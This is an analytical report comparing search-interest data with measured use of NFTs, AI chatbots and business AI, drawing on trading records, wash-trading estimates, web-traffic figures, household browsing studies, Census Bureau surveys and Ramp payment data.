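Other measures of activity peaked later than searches. *Trading volume on top NFT marketplace OpenSea down 99%* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022) reports that OpenSea's record day was 1 May 2022, when the tracker DappRadar put trading at $2.7 billion. The article's figures imply about 36,000 users that day. On 27 January, OpenSea had nearly 55,000 users and $207 million of trading, according to DappRadar figures reported by Artnet News. The record day therefore had about 13 times as much trading as the January day, but about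 a third fewer users.

The number of wallets, the accounts that hold tokens, also kept growing for a while. Chainalysis, a firm that analyses blockchain records, estimated that 950,000 wallet addresses bought or sold an NFT in the first quarter of 2022, and another 491,000 in April alone (Fortune, 2022). Searches fell that spring before the number of traders did.

Searches for "Web3" held up longer than searches for NFTs. Technext's *Bitcoin is waning in global popularity as Web3 gains relevance* (2022) put them at 88 out of 100 in late October 2022, after a record earlier that year, although the NFT market had lost most of its sales by then. China had the highest score of any country, and Singapore was second at 22. But the scores are relative to each country's total Google searches, and Google is blocked in mainland China, so a fairly small group of programmers and traders who get round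 the block could put China at the top. Within about a year of the hype, searches for both "Web3" and "blockchain" were in steep decline, according to *Is Blockchain Dead?*, a blog post by the software company Splunk.

### Cryptocurrency prices as a common cause

NFT searches and sales may have moved together partly because both followed the price of cryptocurrency, which most buyers paid with. In *The NFT Hype*, Pinto-Gutiérrez, Gaitán and colleagues (2022) used 193 weeks of data up to August 2021. They found that Bitcoin's returns over the previous four weeks helped to predict changes in NFT searches, but the searches did not help to predict Bitcoin's returns. The effect was small. If Bitcoin's weekly return was 10 percentage points higher, the next week's change in the search score was about half a point higher.

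*Bubble Prediction of Non-Fungible Tokens (NFTs)* describes a similar result for trading, from the researcher Lennart Ante.

In a 2022 paper, Ante found that Bitcoin's price helped predict NFT sales, and that the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, helped predict the number of active NFT wallets. The paper also cites work by Dowling that found little connection between the price swings of NFTs and those of cryptocurrencies, so the link may be limited to sales and active wallets.

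Search data added little to forecasts of NFT trading. *The impact of retail investor attention* (Aboobaker, 2023) combined 13 search terms into one index, which had only a minor effect on the trading volume of six NFT collections. It also found some evidence that searches followed the market rather than led it. *Granger-Causal Effects of Consumer Behavior on NFT Sales* (Angelov, 2024) found that monthly sales from 2017 to 2023 tended to run in long streaks, so last month's sales are already a strong baseline for predicting this month's.

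### Wash trades, extra wallets and rewards

A wash trade is a sale in which the same person is both buyer and seller, usually through two wallets. Because the money returns to its owner, the trader can set any price, and the sale still adds to the marketplace's trading volume. Some traders do this to make an NFT look valuable, and others do it because a marketplace pays them to trade.

LooksRare, a rival to OpenSea that opened in January 2022, paid its users in its own token, LOOKS, according to how much they traded. If the tokens were worth more than the fees, a trader could profit by selling an NFT back and forth between two wallets. *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) gives the example of Meebit #17021, a cartoon character that changed hands 32 times between the same two wallets on 17 January 2022, in the week when searches for NFTs peaked.

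Estimates of wash trading differ greatly between marketplaces. The estimates in the table come from *NFT Bubbles* (2023), *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (2024), *A Game of NFTs* (2022) and *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023).

| Where | Wash trades as a share of value traded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSea | 2.3% | *NFT Bubbles* |
| Blur | 10.8% | *NFT Bubbles* |
| Blur | 29.9% | *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* |
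| X2Y2 | 84.2% | *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* |
| LooksRare | 84.8% | *A Game of NFTs* |
| LooksRare | 94.5% | *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* |
| Popular collections | 0.12% | *The Dark Side of NFTs* |

LooksRare, X2Y2 and Blur all rewarded trading, which probably explains most of the gap between them and OpenSea. When LooksRare cut its rewards, wash trading there fell sharply. The estimate of 0.12% is so low partly because it counted only sales in which ether passed between seller and buyer within about 20 minutes. It would have missed a trader who waited an hour or used a third wallet. Because wallets are anonymous, no method can be certain.

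For the market as a whole, Tse and Esposito, on the London School of Economics' business blog, put wash trading at 80% of volume in January 2022 and 58% of all trades that year. The two trackers behind the earlier table differ by a similar proportion. BeInCrypto's source recorded $16.5 billion of trading in January, and CoinGape's source, CryptoSlam, recorded $4.9 billion. CryptoSlam removes trades it considers manipulation, so wash trades may account for much of the difference. Fortune (2023), for example, reported that it was removing $577 million of trades from Blur. But *A Game of NFTs* could confirm only $3.4 billion of wash trades, so either its method missed many or the two trackers also differ for other reasons.

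Wash trading distorts the number of trades much less than their dollar value. On LooksRare, it made up 94.5% of the value but only 22.1% of the transactions. The number of trades is therefore a better guide to activity than their total value, at least where bots are rare.

Wallet counts overstate the number of users because one person can open many wallets for free and without giving a name. People usually do this to collect more of an airdrop, a handout of free tokens to a service's early users, since each wallet may receive its own share. *Airdrops* (2023) describes a campaign in July 2023 in which one organiser ran more than 20,000 wallets on a network called ZKsync Era and set up an exchange to simulate customers.

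It is harder to say how many NFT wallets are duplicates, but CryptoSlam's weekly figures give a rough idea of how unreliable the count is. EconoTimes' *Weekly NFT Sales Reach $42.13 Million; Ethereum Ranks First* (2026) reported 216,012 buyers on 31 October, and its *Ethereum Leads $34.95 Million Weekly NFT Sales Snapshot for Nov. 10* (2026) reported 20,610. A week later there were 86,041. Weekly sales stayed between about $35 million and $42 million. If the lowest figure is closest to the number of regular customers, up to nine-tenths of the October addresses were extra wallets or passing visitors, though a fault in one of the tallies would also explain the drop. One organiser with 20,000 wallets would have nearly doubled the 10 November count.

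Rewards can also bring in real people who have little interest in the product. OpenSea had more than 500,000 users a month at its peak and 74,400 in April 2024, according to NFTgators. In early June 2025, after launching a new version of its site and a rewards programme, it had 236,091 users in about nine days. Yet The Block's *OpenSea hits highest monthly users since 2023 as OS2 exits beta* (2025) reported $81 million in trading for May, compared with more than $5 billion in January 2022. The Block's *Ethereum NFT traders rebound to 2022 levels* (2025) described the return of traders as a sign that NFTs were shifting from speculation to practical use, but the rewards are a simpler explanation. The new site also let people trade ordinary crypto tokens, so some of its users may not have bought an NFT at all.

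### Stablecoins and the fading of the label

NFT sales collapsed along with searches, but other parts of Web3 did not. Stablecoins are tokens that companies design to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. People use them to move money between crypto exchanges, to save in dollars and, increasingly, to make payments. *Stablecoins and the Emerging Hybrid Monetary Ecosystems* (2025) put the total supply at about $240 billion in May 2025, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of stablecoins in shop payments, put it at more than $300 billion by October. Supply therefore grew by at least a quarter in five months, long after searches for Web3 had faded. Even in the 2022 slump, when trading on exchanges fell steeply, the number of stablecoin transactions held steady or grew.

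The more famous figure for stablecoins is the value of transactions, which *Scaling laws of Stablecoin Transactions* (Nurujjaman, 2026) puts at $33 trillion to $35 trillion for 2025. This total appears to include automated transfers. If it consisted only of ordinary payments, each dollar of the supply would have changed hands more than 110 times in the year on average, or about once every three days. Software can easily move money that often. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (2026) found that single bot addresses on Solana, another blockchain, had made up to 7 million transactions.

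Stablecoin supply is a safer measure than transactions, because a bot that passes the same coin back and forth does not create a new one. But supply shows how much money people keep in stablecoins, not how many people use them or what for. Much of the use is still trading. Tether's USDT, the largest stablecoin, averaged $30.7 billion a day on exchanges. The share of American shoppers who pay with cryptocurrency was no higher in 2025 than in 2021, so the growth in supply has not come from them. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026) found that stablecoins were marginal at crypto firms in Austria until 2023 and that flows have been much larger since.

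Someone who wants to send dollars abroad using stablecoins has no reason to search for "Web3", just as a firm could move its email to the cloud without searching for "cloud computing". But "cloud computing" described one set of services, most of which grew, while "Web3" covered NFTs, stablecoins, games and much else. Some of these grew while others declined, so no single search term could have tracked them all.

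### News stories and company announcements

News coverage of NFTs grew very quickly in 2021, but sales grew much faster. White and colleagues found 207 articles with NFTs in the headline in the last quarter of 2020 and nearly 12,000 in the last quarter of 2021. They tested whether the previous week's news helped predict each day's trading, after accounting for past trading, new NFTs, the number of traders and returns.

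More news predicted more trades and more traders about two days later. The effect on trades lasted roughly a week, and the effect on the number of traders only a few days. The result for traders was no longer significant under another common estimation method. Negative articles had no such effect, but only 9% of the articles were negative. Trading also predicted news. The data stop in December 2021, just before the market fell, so they can't show whether news would have predicted the fall.

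Many of these stories were about companies' plans. In December 2021, *Google Searches for NFTs Outpace Crypto for the First Time* (Otieno, 2021) cited preparations by Nike and Adidas as evidence of mainstream adoption. Nike bought RTFKT, a maker of virtual trainers, that month and announced three years later that it was winding the business down. Meta let people sell NFTs through Instagram in 2022 and dropped the feature in 2023. Mark Cuban, then the majority owner of the Dallas Mavericks, said in 2021 that the basketball team was looking for a way to turn its tickets into NFTs, but it never did, according to *32 NFT predictions that aged like milk* (Tomlin, 2026). Some prominent blockchain projects without NFTs also failed. IBM and the shipping company Maersk closed TradeLens, their shared system for shipping records, in early 2023 because too few companies in the industry had joined.

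These examples show that an announcement is weak evidence of lasting use, but they don't give a failure rate. Tomlin picked predictions that had gone wrong. PYMNTS's *More Than 100 Crypto Projects Have Folded in 2026* (2026) counts closures in the first seven months of the year but doesn't include the number of projects at the start. Finding the rate would require listing every corporate project announced in, say, the last quarter of 2021 and checking which ones still had customers five years later.

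### What a forecaster could have known in early 2022

In the third week of January 2022, almost all the attention data was rising. Searches for NFTs had nearly doubled in three weeks, and in Christmas week they had overtaken searches for "crypto". They were also well ahead of searches for Ethereum, the blockchain most NFTs use, as Haig later noted in *Crypto Tourists Exit Amid Bear Market Bummer, Search Data Suggests*. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that interest was growing quickly, but nothing in the search data indicated that it was about to peak. On 20 January, CoinDesk reported a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the NFT market would be worth more than $80 billion by 2025. Tomlin puts the market's value in August 2026 at about $1.7 billion.

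By March the forecaster would have seen searches fall by more than half. A forecast that assumed the decline would continue would have been right about the value of NFT sales but wrong about the number of wallets that spring. It would not have predicted anything about stablecoins.

Public blockchain records gave better clues. White and colleagues calculated that the median return on reselling an NFT fell from 11% in 2018 to 3% in 2020 and 1% in 2021, the market's best year. At least half of the wallets that bought an NFT in 2021 did not sell one that year, leaving a large stock of NFTs that owners might try to sell if prices fell. Removing LooksRare's trades would have shown how much of January's surge came from people trading with themselves.

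The NFT boom seems to have drawn in few Americans who were new to crypto. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that 16% of American adults told Pew Research Center in 2022 that they had invested in cryptocurrency, almost the same share as in September 2021. Searches for NFTs peaked between the two surveys.

The additional data would have supported a lower forecast, but would not have made it possible to predict when the fall would come. Angelov found that changes in buyers' average spending came up to four months before changes in sales, but still advises against using the model for precise forecasts because the market can reverse suddenly.

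## Consumer use of AI chatbots

Trying a chatbot takes less commitment than buying an NFT. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people in most countries could use it for free the day they heard of it. It was only a website at first, so searches for its name should have tracked use closely for the first few months.

### Searches and visits

The World Bank paper *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2024) compared weekly worldwide searches for "ChatGPT" with monthly visits to the site from its launch to March 2024. Both rose steeply after the launch, slowed after mid-2023 and fluctuated around holidays. The web-analytics firm Semrush estimated that monthly visits reached 2.5 billion in May 2023 and then levelled off at about 2 billion.

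Liu and Wang call the correlation between searches and visits strong, but they give no coefficient and do not test whether searches moved first. Their data could hardly settle that question, because monthly visits would not show a lead of a week or two and the seventeen months include only one big rise. They meant the comparison as a check on the traffic data, but it is a fairly weak one. Most of the tools that Semrush relies on work only with Google, so a change in how many people google "ChatGPT" could move both series.

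Visits to ChatGPT more than doubled in the year to April 2025, according to *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), the sequel to Liu and Wang's paper. The earlier plateau therefore did not mean that ChatGPT had already reached much of its potential market, as Liu and Wang had thought it might.

| April | Visits in the month | Users | Visits per user |
|---|---|---|---|
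| 2023 | 1.55 billion | 378 million | 4.1 |
| 2024 | 2.09 billion | 391 million | 5.4 |
| 2025 | 4.46 billion | 555 million | 8.0 |

In the first of these years, the number of users grew by only 3%, but visits per user rose by about 31%. In the second, users grew by 42% and visits per user by 50%, while the average visit lengthened from 7 minutes to 15. Adoption had not reached the top of an S-curve in early 2024, although the flat search index could have suggested that it had, and visits would have given the same false impression.

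Survey data were a better guide to adoption. Liu and Wang cite Pew Research Center figures showing that 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023 and 23% by February 2024. New people in the United States were still trying it during months when worldwide visits and searches were flat.

Estimates of past web traffic can also change. Liu and Wang report that ChatGPT had about 500 million monthly users from mid-2023, but the estimates that Liu and colleagues downloaded a year later show 391 million for April 2024. Liu and Wang also found that middle-income countries had overtaken rich ones by March 2024, with about half of ChatGPT's traffic, whereas the later estimates show rich countries producing 55% in April. Semrush revises its estimation method from time to time, which probably explains most of the difference, though changes in how the World Bank classifies countries may have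 contributed.

### Counting visitors

Searches show interest in a chatbot but, unlike visits of even ten seconds, don't record use. Economists have nonetheless used search interest as a proxy for AI adoption. *Google Trends*, an entry in Empirical Economics of AI's dataset catalogue, lists five such papers but describes the data as "limited for actual usage measurement".

In *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, the OECD.AI team estimates the share of the population that visited ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in a given month, which is a measure closer to adoption. The team uses SimilarWeb's estimates of unique visitors, without double-counting people who visited more than one of the three. It leaves out other chatbots because nearly everyone who uses them also uses one of these.

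Across 37 countries, the average share of the population using AI chatbots rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. Over 2025, the share rose from 36% to 63% in Singapore, the highest rate of all, and more than doubled in Japan and Türkiye. Unlike Google Trends, the data also include a rough breakdown by age. In February 2026, over half of people aged 25 to 34 used a chatbot, compared with about 8% of those aged 65 and over.

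The team compared its figures with two others for 2025.

| Source | Who counts as a user | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| OECD.AI | Visitors to one of the three sites in a month, out of the whole population | 27% |
| Microsoft | People who used AI in the past six months | 30% |
| Eurostat | People aged 16 to 74 in the EU who used generative AI in the past three months | just under 33% |

This order is expected from the definitions, since people have less time to qualify as users in one month than in three or six, and the OECD.AI figure includes small children in the population. Some Eurostat respondents may also have counted the AI summaries above Google's results as generative AI.

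Across countries, the OECD.AI measure has a correlation of 0.63 with Eurostat's survey and 0.78 with Microsoft's estimates. It therefore shares about 40% of its variation between countries with the survey and 61% with Microsoft's estimates. These correlations are strong enough to separate countries with heavy use from those with light use, but too weak to rank countries with similar rates. Like the OECD.AI measure, Microsoft's estimates come from records of use rather than survey answers, which may be why the two agree better.

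Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* puts use at 24.7% of working-age people in the richer countries it calls the Global North, below the 30% in the table. One possible reason is that the table's figure is an average of national rates, which gives Singapore as much weight as the United States.

The OECD.AI measure counts only website visits. It misses use through phone apps and through programming interfaces, which many companies use to build AI into their own products. If users move from the website to the app, as Facebook's did, the measure will grow more slowly or fall while use keeps growing. The true rise in 2025 was therefore probably larger than ten points.

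Estimates of how intensively people use chatbots agree even less. OECD.AI, using SimilarWeb data, estimates that the average visit lengthened from about 4.5 minutes in mid-2024 to over 5.5 in early 2026. Liu and colleagues, using Semrush data, estimate that it doubled to 15 minutes by April 2025. The two estimates cover different countries, but that can hardly explain an almost threefold gap.

### School terms and weekends

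Ben-Zion, Michaeli and Finkelstein (2026) found in *From Search to GenAI Queries* that American searches for ChatGPT in 2024–25 rose and fell with the school year, much as searches for "kinetic energy" did. They looked only at searches that Google files under science, which probably overrepresents students, so the seasonal swing in all searches for ChatGPT may be smaller.

Chatbot use follows a similar pattern. Liu and Wang found that visits to ChatGPT were about 40% lower at weekends than on weekdays, and that visits from desktop computers halved. Web traffic to generative AI sites also dipped in the summer of 2023, which Mora-López and colleagues attributed to university holidays. A summer fall in searches for ChatGPT therefore reflects a real but temporary fall in use, which observers in August 2023 could easily have mistaken for the end of a fad.

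The simplest remedy is to compare each week with the same week a year earlier, as Ben-Zion and colleagues did for physics topics. The swings may also weaken as users get older, because most people aged 35 or over don't have exams. According to OECD.AI, that group's share of chatbot visitors rose from 38% in February 2024 to 48% two years later.

### Searches that move to the chatbot

Chatbots also change the search data, because people ask them questions they used to type into Google. This affects the index for every technology, including those unrelated to AI.

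The best evidence comes from Comscore, which records the browsing of American households that agree to it. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used records from over 200,000 households between 2021 and 2024. Households choose whether to adopt ChatGPT, so users and non-users may differ for reasons other than ChatGPT. To account for this, Blank and colleagues measured how much of each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was on sites that did things a chatbot can do. They used this to predict who would adopt ChatGPT, then estimated its effect from the predicted differences in adoption. Adopters spent less time on sites that a chatbot can replace, such as search engines and news.

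Blank and colleagues also cite Padilla and others, who found that people make fewer informational Google searches after adopting a chatbot but as many navigational ones. If that holds generally, fewer searches for a technology will come from people finding out what it is, and a larger share will come from people who already use it.

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, followed 45,386 households in Comscore's data from October 2024 to July 2025. They dated a household's adoption of ChatGPT to the first of three consecutive weeks in which it used the site. Only 1,008 households met this definition. They compared each one's searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo with those of households that adopted later. Before adopting, the households averaged 35.3 searches a week.

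| Weeks since adoption | Change in weekly searches | Share of the earlier average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | +8.8 | +25% |
| 4 to 19 | −5.7 | −16% |
| 20 to 30 | −13.8 | −39% |

The last row seems to depend on even fewer households than the 1,008. The data end in July 2025, so households that adopted in spring had barely reached week 20. The row's estimate for all adopters is almost identical to the one for the 366 households that adopted before 5 February.

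Shi and colleagues warn that ChatGPT may not have caused the decline. Someone who starts looking for a job may start using ChatGPT and search Google more at the same time, then search Google less after finding work. This would produce the same pattern in the table even if ChatGPT had replaced no searches.

Their second design avoids that problem by using a date that OpenAI set. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI let people without an account use ChatGPT Search, which looks things up on the web. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had already been using ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Gemini but never ChatGPT. ChatGPT use rose slightly in the first group, but the estimated overall change in conventional searches was zero. The margin of error was nearly four searches a week either way, about a fifth of the median ChatGPT household's weekly searches.

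This does not contradict the 39%, because the first design covers people who started using a chatbot, while the second covers people who already had one and gained a feature.

Among households that had searched less than the median, searches fell by 3.7 a week, or 36%. This result is hard to believe in full, because those households gained about one extra ChatGPT session every nine weeks. If the extra sessions had caused the fall, each would have replaced about 34 searches. ChatGPT Search may have let these households replace more searches with conversations they were already having, but some of the effect could come from differences between ChatGPT and Gemini users.

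Google Trends shows signs of the same shift. Ben-Zion and colleagues found that searches for most of the physics topics they examined fell between 2022–23 and 2024–25 in more than 20 countries, and views of Wikipedia's physics articles fell too. The declines were larger where people don't speak English. Liu and Wang took about 30 words that ChatGPT had named as likely to be affected, such as "translate", "write" and "learn", and tested whether a country's searches for each depended on its ChatGPT visits in the previous month. Only three results were statistically significant. Searches for "chat" and "AI" rose with ChatGPT use, as one would expect, and searches for "learn" fell. With 30 words, one or two would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the result for "learn" is weak evidence on its own. The test also does not show whether searches can predict use, because it used ChatGPT visits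 to predict later searches.

Chatbot use makes old and new search peaks for other technologies hard to compare. Someone who wondered what an NFT was in 2021 probably asked Google, but in 2026 the same person might ask a chatbot about a similar new technology, and Google Trends wouldn't record the question. A lower peak today could mean less interest, or just as much interest expressed elsewhere.

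### Why Google reports more searches

Google's total searches are growing, according to its parent company, Alphabet, even if adopters search much less. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the number of searches was growing at its fastest yearly pace in five years and credited the company's AI features (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google Search query growth hits five-year high*). He gave neither the rate nor the total.

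Part of the explanation is that few of the households in Shi and colleagues' data used ChatGPT. At most about 7.9% of Comscore's households visited the site in any month. If all of those had cut their searches by 39% and nobody else had changed, total searches would have fallen by only about 3%. The study also covers only desktop computers in one country, and it ended more than a year before Pichai's statement. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports SimilarWeb's finding that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, but they could each be using it less.

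What counts as a search has also changed. AI Mode, a part of Google Search, answers questions in conversation and lets people ask follow-ups. *AI Mode Queries in Search Console*, a study by the software vendor GSC Wizard, reports that Google counts each follow-up as a new query in Search Console, its reporting tool for website owners. Google may or may not count searches the same way in Alphabet's totals. If it does, one long conversation about a holiday could add ten searches where the same research used to take three.

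Google's AI Mode had 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. In *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, Goodwin (2026) reports that it accounted for 6.8% of searches in SimilarWeb's data for October 2026, and that the average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January. If the 6.8% counts every prompt, longer conversations would have raised total searches by about 3.5% in nine months without any increase in users or sessions.

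Google's revenue is consistent with this. Sales from Search and related products grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*) and 17% in the second (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Sales growth slowed to 12% in the third quarter, even as growth in the number of searches sped up. *Google Search Growth Slows Again, AI Mode Is Partly Why* (Southern, 2026) reports that AI Mode's lower earnings were one of the reasons given. Follow-up questions that bring in little advertising would produce this pattern, though it could have other causes.

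Google Trends divides searches for a term by total searches, so its index can change even when interest in the term doesn't. Suppose people search for a new gadget 1 million times a month, out of 100 million searches. If chatbots take away 10 million of the other searches, the gadget's share rises from 1% to 1.11%. If AI Mode follow-ups instead add 20 million, its share falls to 0.83%. It is unclear which case is closer to what has happened, partly because we don't know whether Google Trends includes follow-ups in its total.

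### AI that people use without looking it up

More and more people use generative AI without going to a chatbot's site or typing its name. According to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026), Google said its AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026. Someone who googles "how long to boil an egg" and reads the summary has used generative AI in some sense, but Google Trends would record the search as interest in eggs, and the OECD.AI measure would not record it.

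Use of assistants built into phones leaves even less trace in search and web-traffic data. Liu and Wang noted in 2024 that Apple and Samsung were adding generative AI to their phones, and Liu and colleagues list use through assistants such as Siri among the things that web traffic misses. Phone owners can ask the assistant to summarise an email without searching the web or visiting a chatbot's website. Whether they report this use in a survey depends on whether they think of the feature as AI.

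Growth of this kind could make a search index for chatbots fall while more people use AI every month. The index for "ChatGPT" also covers a shrinking part of the market. According to Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT's share of visits to the leading generative AI tools fell from 89% in April 2023 to 77% in April 2025, and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that few people used before 2025, had moved into second place. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes a SimilarWeb report which found that AI search was no longer essentially just ChatGPT.

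Chatbots have become hard to distinguish from search engines. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests for which ChatGPT looks something up on the web. That count excludes questions ChatGPT can answer without the web, such as what a word means, although Google would count them as searches. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) describes a report from the same month that estimated AI use at 76 billion sessions a month but no longer compared it with search engine use, because the comparison had become unreliable.

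### Launches, first awareness and places

The search index is most useful at the start of adoption. "ChatGPT" was a new word in November 2022, so a rise in searches for it almost certainly reflected interest in the chatbot. The index can date a launch to the week and show when the public first noticed it, which annual surveys cannot do. It works less well for Claude and Gemini because those names already had other meanings.

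Google Trends can also show large differences between places if all the places are in the same query. It lets users compare up to five regions on one scale, as Ben-Zion and colleagues explain, so a score of 80 in one region and 40 in another means the search makes up twice as large a share of all searches in the first.

Even on the same scale, a higher score does not necessarily mean more use per person. By Liu and Wang's figures, India had about 30% as much search-engine traffic as the United States in March 2024 but more than 50% as much traffic to generative AI tools. If people in both countries had searched for chatbots equally often per visit, those searches would have made up a share of all searches about 1.7 times as large in India. Yet Americans made 1.5 visits to ChatGPT per internet user that month, while India was not among the top 30 countries, all of which had about one or more.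 India would have scored higher mainly because its people used search engines less.

Google Trends is also of little use in mainland China, where Google is blocked. In April 2024 the Chinese company Baidu said its chatbot, Ernie Bot, had 200 million users. Semrush, which has difficulty tracking traffic from Baidu's search engine, recorded 6.8 million visits to the chatbot's site that month.

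## Use of AI inside firms

People usually choose the chatbot they use at home, but at work a manager or an engineering team often chooses the AI for everybody. Employees then have little reason to search for it by name on Google, and programs that use it generate few such searches. Attention data therefore track the use of AI in firms even less closely than they track chatbot traffic.

### Few buyers, built-in features and agents

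A small number of buyers account for most business spending on AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers. Kharazian is the lead economist at Ramp, an American company that can see which of its customers pay for AI, and how much, because they pay their bills with its cards and software. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. If these buyers doubled their spending, the extra searches would be far too few to show on a chart that also includes searches by millions of students.

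Firms also get AI through software they already have. An employee whose email program starts offering to draft replies has not searched for AI or bought any. Payment records miss this too. Ramp (2025) estimated that 1% to 2% of its customers paid for Google's AI models, then raised the figure to about 4% after improving its method. It still thought it was missing many firms that get Google's Gemini at no extra charge with Google's office software, Workspace.

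The third reason is that much of the heaviest use goes through programming interfaces. A developer might search once for how to connect a program to Claude, and the program, or an agent built on it, can then send the model ten requests a day or ten million without anyone searching again.

Google's usage data suggest that public interest in AI is only weakly linked to its use. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, found that a country's use of Google's AI per person rises by about 0.9% for every 1% rise in its GDP per person. They also found that no single factor, including public interest in AI topics, easily explains the differences between countries. Most of this use is personal, so interest in AI would probably explain even less about use inside firms.

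### Two rewordings of one survey

The Census Bureau's survey is the best measure of how many American firms use AI. It covers 1.2 million firms in rotating groups of 200,000 and gets about 20,000 replies every two weeks.

In November 2025 the Bureau widened its question from the use of AI in producing goods or services to its use in any business function. Allen reports that the rate rose by 159% in manufacturing with the change, against 47% in professional services such as law and consulting. A factory that used AI only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. For a consultancy, writing documents is close to producing the service, so fewer answers changed. Comparing industries with the old series would have exaggerated how far manufacturers were behind.

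European data had suggested a larger effect. According to the St. Louis Fed, 35% of EU firms that use AI use it for marketing or sales and 21% use it in production, so the share using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production. Applied to American firms, that ratio implied that 34% used AI for some purpose in early 2025, when 7% reported using it in production, and 45% by October, when the rate under the old question had reached 10%. Under the new question, 17% of firms reported using AI.

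Economists at the St. Louis Fed think part of the remaining gap comes from the wording of the European survey. It asks separately about eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, while the American survey asks one general question with a few examples. A list reminds people of things they had forgotten or had not thought of as AI. So Eurostat's 20% for 2025 and the Census Bureau's 17% don't show that European firms were ahead.

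The Bureau's change also means that figures from before and after it can't be compared directly. In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Kharazian supports the new question but reports that a Census economist opposed it because the Bureau would no longer be able to track the rise in AI use from 2023 to 2025. Both seem right. The new question is closer to what most people mean by using AI, but the survey can't show how much AI use grew between, say, the start of 2025 and the start of 2026.

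The survey's wording changed again within a year. In September 2026 the White House ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the survey has used the new term since 19 October. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) quotes the new question, which still explains that the term was formerly AI and gives examples such as chatbots for customer service.

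The change in wording seems to have had little effect on the results. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reproduces the Bureau's figures, gives the rate as 24.6% in the last survey with the old term, 24.2% in the first with the new one and 25.0% in the next. The rate had moved by more than that without any rewording, for example from 18.9% to 17.5% between January and February 2026. The health care sector's rate fell three points at the changeover, from 27.6% to 24.6%, but it had just risen nearly three points in two weeks.

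Eurostat's figures arrive more slowly. Austria collected its 2025 survey answers between February and July, according to Statistics Austria's *ICT usage in enterprises* (2025). EU-wide results come out at the end of the year. The latest EU rate, 20%, is therefore well over a year old in early December 2026. Austria's rate rose from 11% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, so the EU's current rate could easily be several points higher.

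### Payments against surveys

Ramp counts a firm as having adopted AI in a given month if it paid any amount for an AI product that month. By this measure, 55.9% of Ramp's customers had adopted AI in September 2026. The table compares the Census Bureau's rate with other measures for the same months. The McKinsey figure comes from *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), a comparison of adoption measures by an investor in AI companies. The Ramp figure for March comes from Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026), and the other Ramp figures come from its monthly index.

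| Months | Census Bureau | Other measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 7% (first quarter, production only) | Eurostat, any purpose, firms with at least 10 staff | 20% |
| September 2025 | about 10% (production only) | Ramp, any payment for AI | 43.8% |
| March 2026 | 18.9% | Ramp, any payment for AI | 50.4% |
| May and June 2026 | 20.6% | McKinsey, regular use in at least one business function | nearly 90% |
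| September 2026 | 23.8% | Ramp, any payment for AI | 55.9% |
| October 2026 | 24.2% to 25.0% | Ramp, any payment for AI | 56.8% |

McKinsey's rate is the highest because many of its respondents worked for large organisations, where almost anyone can name a department that uses AI. Of its 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure, 88% of surveyed organisations in 2025.

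Ramp's rate is harder to explain. It should be an underestimate, since it leaves out free tools and staff who pay from their own accounts, yet it is more than twice the Census rate. Firm size doesn't account for the gap, which appears among both large and small firms, although the two sources define those groups differently. In September, 65.7% of Ramp's large customers and 50.0% of its small ones paid for AI. In the Census data that Willison charted, the rates were about 41% for firms with 250 or more employees and between 21% and 24% for those with fewer than 50.

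Industry doesn't explain the gap either. Hotels and restaurants have the lowest rate of paying for AI among the industries Ramp lists, but at 33.0% it is still higher than the share of all American firms that reported using AI. Firms that manage their spending through a fairly new financial technology company are presumably readier than other firms to try new software. The survey may also explain some of the gap, since the person who fills in the form may not know what other departments buy. About one in ten respondents tell the Bureau they don't know whether their firm uses AI.

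Others tend to omit this qualification when they repeat the figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, although the figure covers only Ramp's 85,000 customers. Ramp itself often calls these customers "U.S. businesses".

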